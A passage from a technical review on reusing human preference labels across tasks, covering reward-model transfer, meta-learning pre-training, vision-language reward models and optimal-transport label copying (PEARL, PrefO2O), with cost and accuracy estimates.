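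Labels on an agent's current behaviour help that agent most, which is why the 2017 Atari system trained only on the latest 3,000 labels. But a team that hopes to reuse its reward model for the next agent might do better to keep the early labels on clumsy behaviour in the training set.

In a simpler environment with an inner and an outer room, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, the failures had a different cause. The first agent rarely left the inner room, so the labels hardly covered the outer one, and single reward models sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some second agents did much better than the first, but almost as many pursued those false rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced the falsely high scores, and every second agent then did at least as well as the first. Averaging had barely affected the first agents,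 so their performance alone would not have shown its benefit.

The HalfCheetah effect did not appear clearly in the two-room world, and both environments are very simple. McKinney and colleagues warn that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. Still, researchers can easily repeat their test by training a new agent on an old reward model and checking what the agent does before relying on the model.

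### Inputs that don't line up

A neural reward model usually takes a fixed list of numbers in a fixed order, but another robot may have more joints, and another task may track more objects. Liu and colleagues met this problem when they tried to copy labels from one robot-arm task, fitting a nut onto a rod, to another, lifting a cube. They could not use a simple measure of how similar the clips were, because the two tasks' states contain different numbers of values. Their own method avoids this, but it still requires both tasks to use the same actions.

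A reward model trained on one task will produce an error if another task's states have a different length, but it will run normally if the states have the same length and their numbers mean different things. For example, if the tenth number is the position of a drawer in the first task and the height of a cup in the second, the model will reward the robot arm for raising the cup.

Learning a shared description of behaviour can help overcome such differences, as Wang and colleagues do with a small adapter network for each task. The old labels remain usable only to the extent that comparable behaviour in different tasks is described similarly.

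### A label without a reason

These problems would be smaller if people recorded why they preferred a clip. In the drawer example, the label "A is better than B" fits any weights where the weight on smoothness is less than 10 times the weight on opening. The label rules out half of the possible directions for the weights, but it still fits goals as different as "open the drawer, no matter how jerky the motion" and "open it, but mostly move smoothly".

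Suppose the person had instead answered two separate questions, saying that A opened the drawer further and that B moved more smoothly. When the goal changes to closing the drawer, the team can still use both answers by reversing the preference for opening it further and keeping the preference for smooth movement.

Collecting reasons need not take much longer, since CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators gave them for only 9% more time. However, that experiment tested how useful the reasons were for the task at hand. To be useful for a later task, they must include whatever that task depends on. A list of reasons written for opening drawers might cover distance and smoothness but leave out noise, so it wouldn't help someone who later wanted a quiet robot.

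### Second-hand preferences for language models

Language models largely avoid the problem of mismatched inputs. Every prompt and response is text, so a developer can load almost any public preference dataset into the same training program. This makes reuse convenient, but the developer also loses an early sign that the data may not suit the purpose.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of preferences, then tested them on 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model judge compared each response with a reference answer. One of the training sets was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. As the amount of SHP data grew, the models' performance levelled off or got worse, and in all three model families it fell below that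 of the model that had received no such training.

Nobody wrote the SHP labels for this purpose. The dataset counts one comment as preferred to another when it has the higher score on the same post despite appearing later. The timing rule removes one unfair advantage, since an early comment has longer to collect votes. Banerjee and colleagues offer three likely reasons why the labels still misled the models:

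- Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and the customs of a community as well as helpfulness.
- The responses are forum comments, so training on them moves a model away from the style of an assistant.
- Models trained on SHP produced responses of more variable length than any others in the study, which suggests that the data gave them a less consistent example to follow.

The team also tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. They used only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, and took at most one pair from each post. After all these steps, the data still performed worse than better data. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably the preferences themselves, not the topics.

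The experiment does not quite support that conclusion. The cleaning did not test the explanation based on style, because a well-scored comment on an engineering forum is still written like a forum comment. The training procedure also makes the effects of style and labels harder to separate, because each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and only then was trained on the comparisons. Some of the damage may have come from copying Reddit comments, which would have happened even if every label had been right. To test the labels alone, researchers would need to fit a reward model to SHP and use it to score responses written in an assistant's style.

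The same study contains evidence that reused preferences can work. Models trained on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's public dataset, improved steadily on the Anthropic prompts as the number of pairs grew. NVIDIA had collected these labels for its own purposes, and the samples average 1,052 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 180 in Anthropic's dataset. But the labels compare responses from assistants, and the annotators followed explicit guidelines. In the terms of the drawer example, the angle between NVIDIA's idea of a good response and Anthropic's seems small.

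Training on preferences from the same collection as the test prompts may help less than one would expect. Banerjee and colleagues place models trained on Anthropic's own preferences, which came from that collection, between the other two groups. This result deserves little weight because, according to the paper's appendix, the Anthropic data were used only for testing and as a pattern for generated examples.

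Reward models for language also transfer more widely than most of those in robotics. InstructGPT's reward model handled many kinds of prompt, so old labels are more likely to mislead when the standard for judging responses changes than when the prompts do.

A developer can measure the mismatch before training on an old dataset, by having people judge a sample of its pairs under the new instructions. The raw agreement needs a correction, because two people who follow the same instructions also disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 73.5% of pairs of long answers. If x is the share of pairs on which the old and new standards favour the same response, and all errors are independent and equally common in both sets of answers, then

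agreement = 0.735x + 0.265(1 − x)

If the new answers match the old labels on 60% of pairs, the two standards agree on about 71% of them. The match rate would be 73.5% if the standards always agreed and 50% if they were unrelated.

With 400 pairs, the margin of error on x is about 10 percentage points either way. Labeling them costs about $930 in wages at $2.33 per comparison, or 4% of the $23,300 needed to label 10,000 new pairs. The sample also shows which preferences reversed. If most of the reversals involve long answers beating short ones, for example, the developer can drop pairs of that kind and keep the rest.

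## Spreading the labelling cost over many tasks by pre-training

A team can reuse labels from old tasks by keeping each task's labels separate and pre-training a reward model on them to learn how rewards vary between tasks. This can help even when pooling the old labels with a new task's data would mislead the model. The model then needs only enough new labels to identify the new task's reward. The team pays for the old labels once, and each later task costs less to label.

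As far as Hejna and Sadigh knew, their 2022 method was the first in preference-based reinforcement learning to pre-train across many tasks. They argue that the rewards of most robot tasks have parts in common. For example, labels about opening windows and drawers should help a robot learn to open a door, because all three tasks involve reaching for a handle. Their method pre-trains only the reward model and trains the policy for each new task from scratch. They expected adapting a policy directly to take more queries, because fitting a reward model to labelled examples is easier.

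### Finding a good starting point

The method uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general technique for finding initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Write ψ for the weights of the reward model, Dᵢ for the labels of prior task i, and L for the cross-entropy loss. Pre-training repeats three steps:

1. In the inner update, the algorithm copies the weights for each of four prior tasks and moves each copy a small step down the slope of its own task's loss: ψᵢ = ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ).
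2. It measures how well each adapted copy now predicts labels from the same task, L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ). In practice, steps 1 and 2 each use a batch of 32 labels per task.
3. In the outer update, it changes the original weights to reduce the total loss of the adapted copies: ψ ← ψ − β∇ Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ).

The numbers α and β set the step sizes. Each copy has to fit only its own task, so labels for opening and closing a drawer don't cancel out as they do when pooled.

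An example with a single weight w shows how this differs from ordinary training on pooled data. Suppose task A has the loss 0.75w², which is smallest at w = 0, and task B has the loss 0.25(w − 4)², which is smallest at w = 4. With α = 0.5, one inner update moves A's copy three quarters of the way to its best value and B's copy one quarter of the way.

| Training method | Starting weight it finds | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one inner update |
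|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 3.00 | 1.31 |
| Meta-learning | 3 | 7.00 | 0.56 |

Meta-learning finds a reward model that is worse for immediate use but easier to adapt. It starts the weight close to the best value for task B, because new labels correct the weight slowly on B and quickly on task A.

### Adapting to the new task

On a new task, training follows the usual loop. In the robot-arm experiments, the system asked for 8 to 20 answers after every 5,000 steps of practice, choosing pairs on which three reward models disagreed. After each session, it reset the model to the pre-trained weights ψ and refitted it to all the answers collected so far on the new task. It took up to 40 adaptation steps, stopping once the model predicted 95% of the answers correctly. If 40 steps were not enough, it continued with an ordinary training algorithm.

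The reset matters because pre-training prepares the model for a few updates from ψ, not a long series of them. The agent's behaviour also changes between sessions, so a reward model fitted to the early answers may be a poor starting point for fitting the later ones. Hejna and Sadigh tested a version that started from the pre-trained weights but never returned to them. It generally did better than PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, but worse than the full method.

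### Results on new tasks

The main experiment used ten Meta-World tasks for pre-training and six others for testing: closing a window, closing a door, unlocking a door, pressing a button, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. A scripted teacher answered between 200 and 2,500 queries per task, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. The pre-trained method succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. It matched an agent trained on the true reward on every task except pressing the button.

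PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same number of labels as the pre-trained method, but did about as well with 20 times as many. Halving the number of labels for the pre-trained method made little difference to closing the window, unlocking the door or sweeping, so pre-training may reduce the labels needed for those tasks by a factor closer to 40.

Hejna and Sadigh also pre-trained on ten running speeds for a simulated two-legged runner, then set a new target of 1.5 metres per second. About 100 labels were enough, while PEBBLE fell far short with 1,000. The transfer was easy because the new speed lay between two of the training speeds. PEBBLE was also at a disadvantage because it ran without the exploration phase that helps it with walking and running, though they found that this phase added little on the arm tasks.

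The human trials were much smaller. The expert user, who had trouble telling some pairs apart, answered 36 to 100 queries per policy and trained two policies per method on each task. PEBBLE could not learn to close a window from 64 answers, but the method with pre-training could. On a simpler reaching task, four users each got better results with pre-training than with PEBBLE.

Pre-training had a disadvantage in the door-closing task. PEBBLE made some progress because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The pre-trained reward model instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which the researchers cite as a case of earlier tasks constraining the new reward too much.

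For the robot trials, the team trained policies in simulation with scripted answers, then ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. They measured the average distance from the goal at the end of each run.

| Task | With pre-training | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

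Pre-training helped on all four goals, but none of these averages meets the paper's success thresholds of 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

### When the pre-training labels pay for themselves

If every label costs the same, pre-training breaks even after

number of new tasks = pre-training labels / (labels per task without pre-training − labels per task with it)

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on 1.5 million labels. According to the appendix to their paper, they created 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, with objects in different positions, and generated 6,000 labels for each variation. In later papers, Liu and colleagues, who developed PEARL, also say that the method needs 1.5 million labels, but Wang and colleagues give roughly ten thousand, which is less than the total for two variations.

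The table applies the rule to both sizes. For the drawer task, it divides PEBBLE's 25,000 labels by 20. For the other tasks, it uses the budgets in the paper's comparison.

| New tasks like | Without pre-training | With it | Tasks to repay 1.5 million labels | Tasks to repay 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 4,000 | 200 | 395 | 2.6 |
| Unlocking a door | 10,000 | 500 | 158 | 1.1 |
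| Opening a drawer | 25,000 | 1,250 | 63 | 0.4 |
| Sweeping | 50,000 | 2,500 | 32 | 0.2 |

For tasks like opening a drawer, 1.5 million labels pay off after about 63 new tasks, while 10,000 would pay off on the first. (The appendix gives the actual drawer budget as 1,000 labels, which hardly changes the result.)

A program generated the 1.5 million labels from the known rewards of the ten prior tasks, so they took no human time, and the method saved human labels starting with the first new task. People still had to write those rewards, along with the scripted policies that produced most of the behaviour. The method makes sense for a team that already has many simulated tasks with written rewards and wants to teach a robot a task whose reward nobody can write.

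If people had supplied the labels at 5 seconds each, the work would have taken about 2,080 hours, or one person's working year, and cost $41,700 at $20 an hour. Pre-training would then have saved 33 hours, or about $660, on each new task like the drawer.

The number of labels pre-training saves also depends on the best alternative method. SURF, which adds pseudo-labels, learned to open a window with 400 scripted answers. If it could learn to close one with the same number, pre-training would save 200 labels instead of 3,800, and it would take 7,500 such tasks to offset the 1.5 million labels used in pre-training. Pre-training may not need that many labels, though. Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of labels on the new task but did not test how small the pre-training set could be.

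Hejna and Sadigh suggest another free source of labels for when the rewards of prior tasks are unknown. A team with a trained policy for each task can assume, for example, that the drawer-opening policy's behaviour is better at opening drawers than any other policy's. These labels distinguish behaviour for the right task from behaviour for the wrong one, but they don't show which of two successful attempts a person would prefer.

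### Learning from comparisons in context

MAML changes the reward model's weights for each new task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt to a new task with its weights fixed. The transformer takes a few comparisons from the task as part of its input and adjusts its output accordingly, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt.

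In one version, people or programs compare whole runs. A reward model learns R(s, a | D), the reward for action a in state s given the comparisons D from the same task. It trains with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but because D differs between tasks, one network can represent many rewards. The system uses this model to add estimated rewards to recorded runs, then trains a policy that takes a run with its rewards as input and chooses actions for that task. A new task requires one labelled pair of runs and one unlabelled run.

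The other version uses a comparison between two actions at every step and trains the policy directly to favour the preferred one, as direct preference optimisation does for language models. One run contains up to 100 comparisons in the navigation task and 150 in the robot task, so this version needs more labels than "a few examples" suggests.

Dong and colleagues say their approach spreads a "comparable total annotation budget" over the pre-training tasks. Their appendices give the size of that budget. All the labels were synthetic.

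| Test | Pre-training tasks | Comparisons of whole runs | Comparisons of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden square on a 10 × 10 grid | 80 | 400,000 | Up to 8 million |
| Moving a robot hand to a target | 45 | 225,000 | 6.75 million |

The budget is comparable only to the number of labels needed to learn every pre-training task separately at 5,000 labels each. If a new reaching task would also take 5,000 labels from scratch, pre-training would have to replace that labelling on about 45 new tasks to save as many labels as the 225,000 comparisons of whole runs it used. If the new task would take only 700, the number Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot task, it would have to do so on about 320.

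Labels for each step gave better results than comparisons of whole runs. On the robot task, the policy trained on step labels outperformed a similar transformer that had learned from rewards and examples of the best actions. On the grid, the reward-trained transformer was generally better, but the preference-based methods matched it when the runs in the input were good. The policy trained on whole-run comparisons still beat an agent that learned from the true reward for 1,000 episodes on the robot task.

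These tests provide little evidence about transfer between different kinds of task, because the test tasks differed from the pre-training tasks only in the position of the goal. The policy may also have relied little on the preference labels. The runs in its input came from partly trained agents, which probably tended to move towards the target and so revealed its position. According to the appendix, the robot's observations also included the target position. To find out how much the labels contributed, researchers could reverse or remove them and see whether the policy still reached the target.

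### Reward models that take the task as a sentence

Both methods above must infer the goal from answers. A reward model can instead receive the goal as text, such as "pull the drawer out", together with a video of the robot. This removes one obstacle to pooling data from many tasks, because a judgement on a drawer-opening video stays correct when stored with its instruction. Video also avoids the mismatch between robots whose states contain different numbers of values.

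Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained such models to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They combined demonstrations from many robots with recorded attempts that human evaluators had already scored. Nearly all the demonstrations were successful, so the team created more failures by having language models write instructions that a successful video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and by cutting successful videos short. The training set had about 45,000 scored examples.

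No task description appeared in both the training and test sets. On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger model's average error was 0.665 points, compared with 0.892 for the same vision-language model before this training. Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes, and the error on one two-armed robot was 1.394 points. The artificial failures were essential for broad coverage, and without them the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

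The team then used the larger model to improve a real robot arm's policy on two tasks that the model had not seen in training. For comparison, a person marked each attempt as a success or failure.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
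| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences between the larger model and the person could be due to chance, but the larger model's gains over the original policy are too large for that. The model replaced only a modest amount of human labour. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person gave at least 86 verdicts per task. The automatic reward would save more labour on longer training runs, or for a team that wants robots to practise unattended.

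Comparisons can improve general-purpose reward models further. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people. It learned to estimate progress through a task and also to choose the better of two videos. The team produced the comparisons without new human labels, by assuming that

- a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task;
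- a video that matches the instruction is better than one of another task;
- a video running forwards is better than one in which part of it runs backwards and undoes the progress.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new videos they recorded at three institutions, which included robots that were not in the training data. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts matched the correct order. The table shows how each part of the training affected the result.

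| Training | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts added | 0.64 |

A tau of 0.64 would mean the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly, if it never gave two attempts the same score. (The paper's table gives 0.64, but its text gives 0.66.) The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 on the same videos. In a separate simulated test, with training and test tasks drawn from different sets, comparisons and failed attempts together raised tau from 0.63 to 0.92.

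General knowledge of images and language was also necessary. When the team replaced the pre-trained vision-language model with a smaller network without this knowledge, tau on the new videos fell to 0.01. But general knowledge alone may not be enough. *TOPReward* (2026) uses an existing vision-language model without any reward training. It asks the model whether a video completes the task and uses the probability of "true" as the reward. It reports up to 10 successes in 10 trials on tasks where ordinary imitation had 7, but it scored only 0.13 in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Each team tested its own method on its own recordings, which probably favoured that method.

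In a trial on a real robot, rewards from Robometer raised a pre-trained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Rewards from RoboReward raised it to 55%, partly because that model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. People still had to reset the scene between attempts.

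These models can replace preference labels when the main question is whether the robot followed the instruction. They have learned much less about how people want the task done, because most of the training signals concern completion, and an instruction such as "open the drawer" contains nothing about noise or gentleness. Someone who cares which of two successful attempts the robot makes may still have to compare them.

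### Unfamiliar targets and small source sets

Pre-training helps less, and may do harm, when the target task is unlike the earlier ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better than adaptation when the new task is far outside the range of the old ones, though they did not test this. Their door-closing result shows a milder version of the problem on a task quite similar to the others. The method also requires the old and new tasks to have the same states and actions, so it cannot transfer to a robot with more joints.

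Training on more robots and scenes does not guarantee even coverage, as the RoboReward errors show. A model with a good average can still be unreliable on a particular robot or camera angle. Having people judge a sample of attempts, the same check that works for an old dataset, would reveal this and cost far less than labelling the task from scratch.

The meta-learning method did poorly when Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline with a small pre-training set of 100 labels on each of three source tasks, even with another 100 human labels on the target task. The test reduced both the number of tasks and the number of labels, so it is unclear which shortage mattered more. With three tasks, the starting point reflects only three ways a reward can vary. The inner and outer updates in each round of pre-training use 64 labels per task, which is already most of the 100 available. A team with only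 a few hundred human labels from earlier tasks therefore has little reason to expect the twentyfold saving.

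## Copying labels from an old task to a new one

A team with only a few hundred old labels can try to copy them to the new task instead of pre-training on them. It matches clips from the old task to clips from the new one, then gives each pair of new clips the label a person gave the matching pair of old clips. These copied labels are called pseudo-labels, and an ordinary preference-based method then trains on them. If this works, the new task needs no human labels, which is called zero-shot transfer.

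The difficulty is deciding which clips match. A clip of an arm pressing a button and a clip of an arm opening a window show different objects in different places, and the numbers that describe one clip may not correspond to those that describe the other.

### Matching clips by their distances

PEARL, first released in 2023, takes its matching method from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The solution is a transport matrix T, whose entry T(i, j) is the share of the sand that moves from source clip i to target clip j. With four source clips and four target clips, each clip holds a quarter of the sand, so each row and each column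 of the matrix adds up to 1/4.

Ordinary optimal transport needs a cost for moving sand from any source clip to any target clip, which is hard to define when the two tasks describe their states differently. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this by using only distances within each task. It looks for the matrix that minimises

mismatch = Σ |d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(yⱼ, yⱼ′)|² · T(i, j) · T(i′, j′)

where the x's are source clips, the y's are target clips, and the sum runs over all combinations. Two source clips that lie close together should go to two target clips that also lie close together. No term compares a source clip with a target clip.

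In PEARL, Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two clips using their recorded states and actions. Their solver blurs the matrix slightly, which speeds up the calculation, but Zhu and colleagues warn that too much blurring obscures the structure that the matching depends on.

### From matches to votes

PEARL then lets the source labels vote on each target pair. Write z = 1 if the first clip in a pair is better and z = 0 if the second is. The vote for target clips yⱼ and yⱼ′ is

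z(yⱼ, yⱼ′) = Σ T(i, j) · T(i′, j′) · z(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

so a source pair counts for more if its two clips match the two target clips well. PEARL rescales the votes to run from 0 to 1 and rounds each one to a plain answer.

Suppose, for example, that each task has two clips. In source clip x₁ the arm presses a button, and in x₂ it waves about, so a person preferred x₁. In target clip y₁ the arm opens a window, and in y₂ it waves about. The two clips in each task are 3 units apart.

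| Transport matrix | Mismatch | Vote for y₁ | Vote for y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ goes to y₁, and x₂ to y₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ goes to y₂, and x₂ to y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each source clip splits evenly | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Matching successful clips from the old task with successful clips from the new one gives the right label, but matching them with failed clips fits the distances equally well and gives the wrong label, because the distance between a good clip and a bad one is the same in both directions. PEARL's solver starts by weighting the two matchings equally, and in this symmetrical case it would stay there, leaving the votes for each label tied.

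More clips break the tie only if good clips are spread out differently from bad ones. Suppose a source task has two good clips 1 unit apart and two bad clips 4 units apart, with 5 units between any good clip and any bad one. If the target clips have the same layout, matching the close pair with the close pair gives a mismatch of 0, and the reverse gives 2.25. Choosing the smaller mismatch then gives correct labels for comparisons between good and bad clips. But in some target tasks the failures may look alike, for example because the arm always stalls in the same place, while the successes vary. The match with the smallest mismatch would then pair good clips with bad ones and reverse all of those labels.

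The same ambiguity appeared in an imitation experiment. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) had a simulated two-legged walker imitate a single recording of a running cheetah-like robot. They rewarded the walker for making the distances among its own states and actions resemble those in the recording. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move forwards or backwards. They also proved that when two tasks differ only by a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a reflection, the method finds an optimal policy, but only up to such a transformation. They suggest running several seeds to find a good policy, but picking out the walker that goes the right way then requires a person or a known reward.

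### Learning from unreliable labels

Since some copied labels will be wrong, PEARL also changes the reward model. For each time step, the network outputs the mean r and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, instead of a single reward. Training computes the usual preference loss on the means, and again on sampled rewards β = r + σε, where ε is random noise. The total is

loss = loss(r) + λ · loss(β) + α · max(0, η − h)

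where h is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with σ, and λ, α and η are settings. Without the last term, training would shrink σ towards zero, because the noise makes the predictions worse, and the result would be an ordinary reward model. Keeping the noise presumably makes it harder for the network to fit one wrong label with a small adjustment.

Liu and colleagues tested a new reward model by flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of scripted labels. It did much better than an ordinary reward model at the higher error rates. With copied labels, it raised the average success rate from 71.2% to 78.1%.

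### Results across ten pairs of tasks

The experiments used fixed recordings of behaviour on each target task, so the agent learned without practising the task itself. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary reward model on 100 to 1,000 scripted labels for the target task.

| Source task | Target task | Copied labels that were right | Success, copied labels | Success, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
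| Pressing a button | Opening a window | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| | Closing a door | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| | Opening a drawer | 76.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| | Sweeping | 69.5% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Closing a tap | Opening a window | 87.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| | Closing a door | 72.0% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| | Opening a drawer | 77.0% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| | Sweeping | 68.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Fitting a nut onto a rod | Moving a can | 70.0% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
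| | Lifting a cube | 63.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 78.1% | 83.8% |

PEARL reached about 93% of the success rate that scripted labels gave. Its labels were almost exactly 75% accurate. In Hejna and Sadigh's small human study, policies started to get worse when label accuracy fell below that level.

Results varied widely around the averages. When the source task was pressing a button, the success rate for closing a door had a standard deviation of 29.5 points across five runs. The apparent advantage in lifting a cube means little, because results there varied by about 20 points with either kind of label, and another method reached 92.4% from scripted labels.

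PEARL's matching made a difference. For comparison, the team also copied labels using a simple measure of how similar the clips in the two tasks were. On the first eight pairs, an ordinary reward model trained on those labels succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the same kind of model trained on PEARL's labels.

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with a scripted teacher, not with a person.

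### How PEARL finds the goal

The source labels contain little information. Each source task supplied four clips. In the Meta-World tasks, which are the first eight task pairs in the table, two clips came from a policy that solves the task and two from a policy that acts at random. Four clips make six pairs, which a person could judge in half a minute at 5 seconds each. The six answers rank only four clips, so they carry at most 4.6 bits of information. PEARL turned them into hundreds of labels.

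On two of the task pairs, Liu and colleagues increased the number of source clips from 4 to 16, which raised the number of comparisons from 6 to 120, but the average accuracy of the copied labels stayed at 81.8%. Changing the source task also made little difference, except for door closing. Labels copied to window opening were 87.0% accurate with either source, and accuracy on the drawer and sweeping tasks differed by about a point or less.

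Much of the copied labels' accuracy may come from one decision about which group of target clips is the good one. If the labels passed on detailed preferences about how an arm should move, their number and origin should matter more. Before matching, PEARL sorts the target clips into two groups of similar clips and draws two from each. This balances the batch, because the matching would pair two of the four clips with good clips from the old task even if all four were failures. If the groups happen to separate good behaviour from bad, four of the six possible pairs contain one clip from each. Identifying the good group correctly makes all four of those labels correct. With guesses on the other two pairs, accuracy averages 83%, compared with 17% if the groups are reversed.

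Such groups exist because of how the team made the recordings. For the Meta-World tasks, the team ran PEBBLE on the target task, with a scripted teacher answering 2,000 queries for the window and the door, 4,000 for the drawer and 8,000 for sweeping. That is 8 to 20 times as many target labels as the comparison method received. The recordings therefore mix an untrained agent's aimless movements with behaviour that already pursues the target goal, and PEARL only has to tell the two apart. PEARL is zero-shot in that it uses none of those labels itself, but the true reward of the target task shaped the data it learned from.

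This objection applies less to moving the can and lifting the cube, because six human operators with three levels of skill made the recordings for these tasks without using preference labels. The operators were still attempting the target task, though, so their recordings showed what the task was. Label accuracy was 70.0% for moving the can and 63.2% for lifting the cube.

An appendix to the PEARL paper examines whether copying works better between similar tasks. Accuracy fell as the distance between tasks grew, with a correlation of −0.67 across ten task pairs on one measure of distance and −0.43 across eight pairs on another. Besides coming from few pairs, these correlations may reflect differences between the target tasks instead of similarity to the source, because on the first measure each Meta-World target is almost equally far from both of its sources. The measures also leave out the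 goal, which distinguishes tasks such as opening and closing the same drawer. Still, the appendix reports that PEARL performs worse when the gap between tasks is large, as it is between simulated walking and running tasks in the D4RL benchmark.

Two of the ten pairs also had their own settings. The team set λ to 0.3 for button to door and 0.1 for the other pairs, and α to 0.02 for button to drawer and 0.01 for the others. A team without target labels or a known reward would have no results to guide its choice of these values. The paper reports that they hardly affect the results, apart from a slight drop when α is large, but it tested this on three other pairs.

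Doing without target labels entirely saves little time, since a person could provide 20 in less than two minutes. When Liu and colleagues combined 5 to 20 scripted target labels with enough copied ones to make 100, the agent opened the window more often than one trained by the standard method on 100 scripted labels.

A few human answers are also enough to check whether the matching came out backwards. Suppose the copied labels are either 75% right or, because every label was reversed, 75% wrong. Comparing them with eleven correct human answers would identify which case applies about 97% of the time. Those answers would take under a minute to give and cost about 30 cents in wages at $20 an hour.

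### Matching pairs in a learned space

PrefO2O, from October 2026, matches learned summaries of behaviour instead of raw recordings. Wang and colleagues first train three networks together on human labels from the source tasks:

- A clip encoder turns each clip into a short list of numbers, z. Every task has its own small adapter for its states and actions, and the remaining layers are shared.
- A preference encoder takes the difference between two clips, z(A) − z(B), and compresses it into a vector. A decoder has to reconstruct the difference from that vector, and a small classifier has to recover the person's answer from it. A further penalty gives the vectors from different source tasks the same average and spread.
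- A reward model scores z, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The agent then trains on the target task using PEBBLE. The clip encoder and reward model start from their trained state and continue to be updated. The preference encoder stays frozen, because otherwise the positions of the labelled source pairs would shift while the system matched new pairs against them.

As the agent produces behaviour, PrefO2O encodes pairs of its clips and matches them to the labelled source pairs by Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Each target pair gets the answer that holds the largest share of the vote among its matches. The system also gives each copied label a weight:

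weight = largest share of the vote · exp(−D / D₀)

D is the decoder's error on the target pair and D₀ is its average error on source pairs. A large error suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the source tasks. If 80% of the vote agrees and the error is average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.29. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.04, and the label barely affects the reward model. PrefO2O also fills only a fifth of each batch with unfamiliar pairs at first, then raises their share as training goes on.

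PrefO2O does the matching during practice, so it needs no recordings from an agent already trained on the target task. The reliance on such recordings is the most serious weakness in the evidence for PEARL.

### What 300 human labels achieved

The team collected 100 human labels from graduate students and staff on each source task. A Meta-World target had three source tasks, so the total was 300 labels, or about 25 minutes of work at 5 seconds each. Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O beat PEARL and the meta-learning method of Hejna and Sadigh on every target task, although the meta-learning method also had human labels from the target. PrefO2O also matched or exceeded agents that learned from scripted target labels or from the true reward. It can beat an agent trained on the true reward because its pre-trained encoder and reward model give it a head start.

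PrefO2O lost 5 to 15 percentage points when the source labels came from a different simulated robot. It usually did somewhat worse with one source task than with several, and how much worse depended on which source task was used.

The team also ran policies trained in simulation on a real Kinova arm, with ten trials per task.

| Task | PrefO2O | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
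| Picking up an object and placing it in a container | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten trials are few, but 13 successes out of 20 against 3 out of 20 is unlikely to be chance.

The comparison with PEARL is somewhat uneven because Liu and colleagues designed it for recordings that already contain purposeful behaviour, but Wang and colleagues made it learn from an agent's own practice. Early in practice, there may be no good clips for PEARL to distinguish from bad ones.

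Another baseline used no source data and got its labels by showing a vision-language model images of the target task. Changing the source robot should not have affected it, but the paper reports that its label accuracy also collapsed when the source labels came from another robot. Something else may have differed between the two sets of tests, which makes it harder to tell what caused PEARL's collapse there.

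### Two tasks with the same drawer

Wang and colleagues examined the direction in their learned space that separates preferred clips from rejected ones, to see what the space represents. A clip's position along that direction correlated most strongly with how much closer the robot's hand came to the relevant object, then with how direct its path was, and then with how smoothly it moved. All three are plausible human preferences about how a robot arm moves, and they apply equally to opening a drawer and closing it.

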